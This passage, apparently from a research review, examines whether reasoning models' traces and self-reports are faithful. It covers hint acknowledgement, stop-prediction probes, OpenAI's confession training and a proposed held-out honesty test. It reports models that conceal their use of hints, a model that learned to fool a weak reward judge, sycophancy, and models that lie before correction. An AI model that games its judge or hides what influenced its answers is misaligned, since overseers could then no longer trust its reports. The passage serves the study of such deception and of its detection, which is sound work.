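The researchers measured sufficiency with a separate model that reads the trace. For the other two properties, they blocked the model's attention to the prompt or to the trace and measured the change in its answer probabilities. They also computed gradients. A token's gradient measures how strongly the answer's loss responds to a small change in that token. If $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ are the total gradient sizes for the prompt, the trace and the answer, the trace's share is

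$$\frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

A higher share suggests that the answer depends more on the trace.

A validation test of these measures compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order. Blocking attention to the trace gave the opposite order, so that measure would have misidentified the more faithful model. But with only two models, a measure that ranked models at random would be right half the time, and the reference ranking came from hint acknowledgement.

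The gradient share also depends on the trace's length. If every token had the same gradient and the answer were ignored, a 300-token trace after a 100-token prompt would have a share of 75%, and a 900-token trace would have 90%. A method that shortens traces could therefore look less faithful by this measure even if the model used its reasoning in the same way.

One of the paper's experiments has the structure needed to test honesty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, using either ordinary reinforcement learning or a version in which only the trace tokens directly changed the model's weights. They then tested both models with wrong hints. The models followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. As ordinary training continued, traces that followed a hint became less likely to acknowledge it explicitly, but the rate of acknowledgment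 stayed stable with the modified training.

A looser count of mentions reached about 90% with the modified training. In the paper's arithmetic experiment, the looser count included any trace that contained the hinted number. The explicit count is better evidence, because a model that follows a hint gives that number as its answer, and its trace can qualify for the looser count just by including that answer.

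### Predicting what the model will do next

If a trace reflects the model's progress, it should help a reader predict what happens next. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks that test how well different methods extract such information. In one, the method predicts from part of a Qwen3-32B trace whether the model will stop thinking within the next 100 tokens.

The researchers sampled 50 continuations from each prefix. A prefix counted as "about to stop" if thinking ended after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 of them, and as "not about to stop" if it continued for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded the other prefixes. Every prefix ended just before Qwen stated an answer, which made the task hard because Qwen often keeps checking after it states one. On one counting problem, it checked its work 13 times without changing its answer.

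Activation probes had an AUROC above 0.90 even on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. GPT-5.2, reading the text, did worse than chance. It predicted an imminent stop for at least 93% of prefixes when its examples or threshold came from other subjects, although the true share was half. A simple classifier based on word frequencies also beat GPT-5.2, so the text contained information that GPT-5.2 missed, and a reader's failure on this test doesn't show that a trace is uninformative.

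Another task was to estimate how undecided the model was, as measured by the spread of its forced-answer probabilities. The best probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar question types. On four unfamiliar question sets, every method typically did worse than guessing the average. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the probes may still have detected relative confidence but put it on the wrong scale.

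Detectors can score well on these tasks by using shortcuts. Longer prefixes are more likely to be near the end, so the researchers balanced the two classes by length. In a task about deference to a professor's hint, detectors did very well when the hint could be wrong, because they could check whether the answer was correct, so the researchers made every hint correct. In a related task about sycophancy, the spread of forced answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.83, so a detector could succeed by recognizing uncertainty without recognizing sycophancy.

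### Training self-report directly

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) also describes a way to train a model to report on its own behavior in a separate output. After GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is asked for a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. The confession never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation.

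Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22% if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, and 5.5% if it did so in 80%.

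In a further experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies a judge. The experiment is the best evidence for training self-report directly.

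Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic who has worked on similar training, questions whether confession training made the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well without it, and nothing in the training tasks specifically encouraged dishonest confessions. OpenAI's researchers checked the model's mistakes before this training and found no intentional omissions, so there may have been no lying for it to remove. Marks thinks the training probably made confessions more thorough. The researchers agree this is possible, but note that the tests used different scenarios and grading instructions from training, which makes simple overfitting to the judge less likely.

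The weak-judge experiment is harder to explain in this way, because the model did learn to cheat during training. But the experiment had no control run that kept the same answer reward but left out confession training. Marks expects that confessions might have improved even without that training as the model learned to cheat, while OpenAI's researchers expect that the confessions' accuracy would have stayed flat.

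Marks's group at Anthropic found clearer evidence of greater honesty by starting with models that lied. Training them to correct their lies raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five test settings. A special honest-only output worked no better than training the model to be honest in general. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) present further results from OpenAI and call their comparison with monitoring the reasoning trace preliminary.

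By Marks's argument, a test of progress reports needs a starting model that reports its progress inaccurately in the test setting, preferably when its activations contain more accurate information. Otherwise, honesty has little room to improve. A confession-style reward would also need a way to check the report, which forced answers and rollouts provide. A judge that only reads the trace could reward a plausible but inaccurate report.

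### A held-out test for a truncation-trained model

One version of the test could train three copies of the same reasoning model on the same questions with the same outcome reward. The first copy gets no other reward. The second is also stopped at random points in its reasoning and states its chance of being right if it had to answer immediately. A Brier penalty compares this number with the copy's accuracy when forced to answer at that point, and applies only to the tokens that state the number. The third copy gets the same penalty, but its target comes from a trace on a different question, cut at the same fraction of its length. This copy can learn how confidence usually rises during a trace, but not how far the current trace has progressed toward an answer.

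The trained measure is the accuracy of these confidence statements. The researcher should use this measure, and none of the others, to train the model and choose when to stop. The researcher should also run each version several times.

The running example shows why the test questions must differ from the training questions. Suppose a model has learned to report 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 at the six cuts of every trace. These numbers are exactly right for trace A. For trace B, the average squared error is

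$$\frac{0.8^2+0.7^2+0.5^2+0.2^2+0^2+0^2}{6} \approx 0.24$$

If 90% of the training traces resemble A, the average error is 0.02 and the model looks honest, but the error rises to 0.21 if 90% of the test traces resemble B.

Editing the prefix is a more direct test. For example, the researcher inserts an error that lowers forced-answer accuracy from 0.8 to 0.3, then asks for a new confidence report. If reported confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.35, it has followed 90% of the change. The model should be able to recognize the error when asked about it directly, since a model that doesn't notice a mistake can honestly remain confident. A second edit adds expressions of doubt or certainty without changing forced-answer accuracy.

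| Held-out test | Result that points to honesty | Result that points to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that the model settles earlier or later than in training | Reports follow the new curves | Reports rise at the usual pace |
| Recognizable error added to the prefix | Confidence falls with accuracy | Confidence barely changes |
| Only the tone of the prefix changed | Confidence barely changes | Confidence follows the tone |
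| Model asked for its chance of success if it continues | Reports follow rollout value | Model repeats its forced-answer estimate |
| Wording compared with internal confidence | Hesitation appears where confidence is low | Hesitation increases everywhere |
| Hints for and against an answer | More acknowledgement, few false alarms | No change, or hints blamed indiscriminately |

The second copy should outperform the other two on these tests. If the third copy does equally well, the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of confidence. Accuracy and trace length should also be similar across the copies, because a difference in either can change several of the measures.

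Failing the hint test should carry less weight than passing it. Estimating how likely an answer is to be right is a different skill from identifying what influenced it. Hase and Potts found no transfer even between two kinds of training on changed questions. A model that passed the other tests but concealed its use of hints could be trusted to report when it had reasoned enough, but not to explain why it chose its answer.
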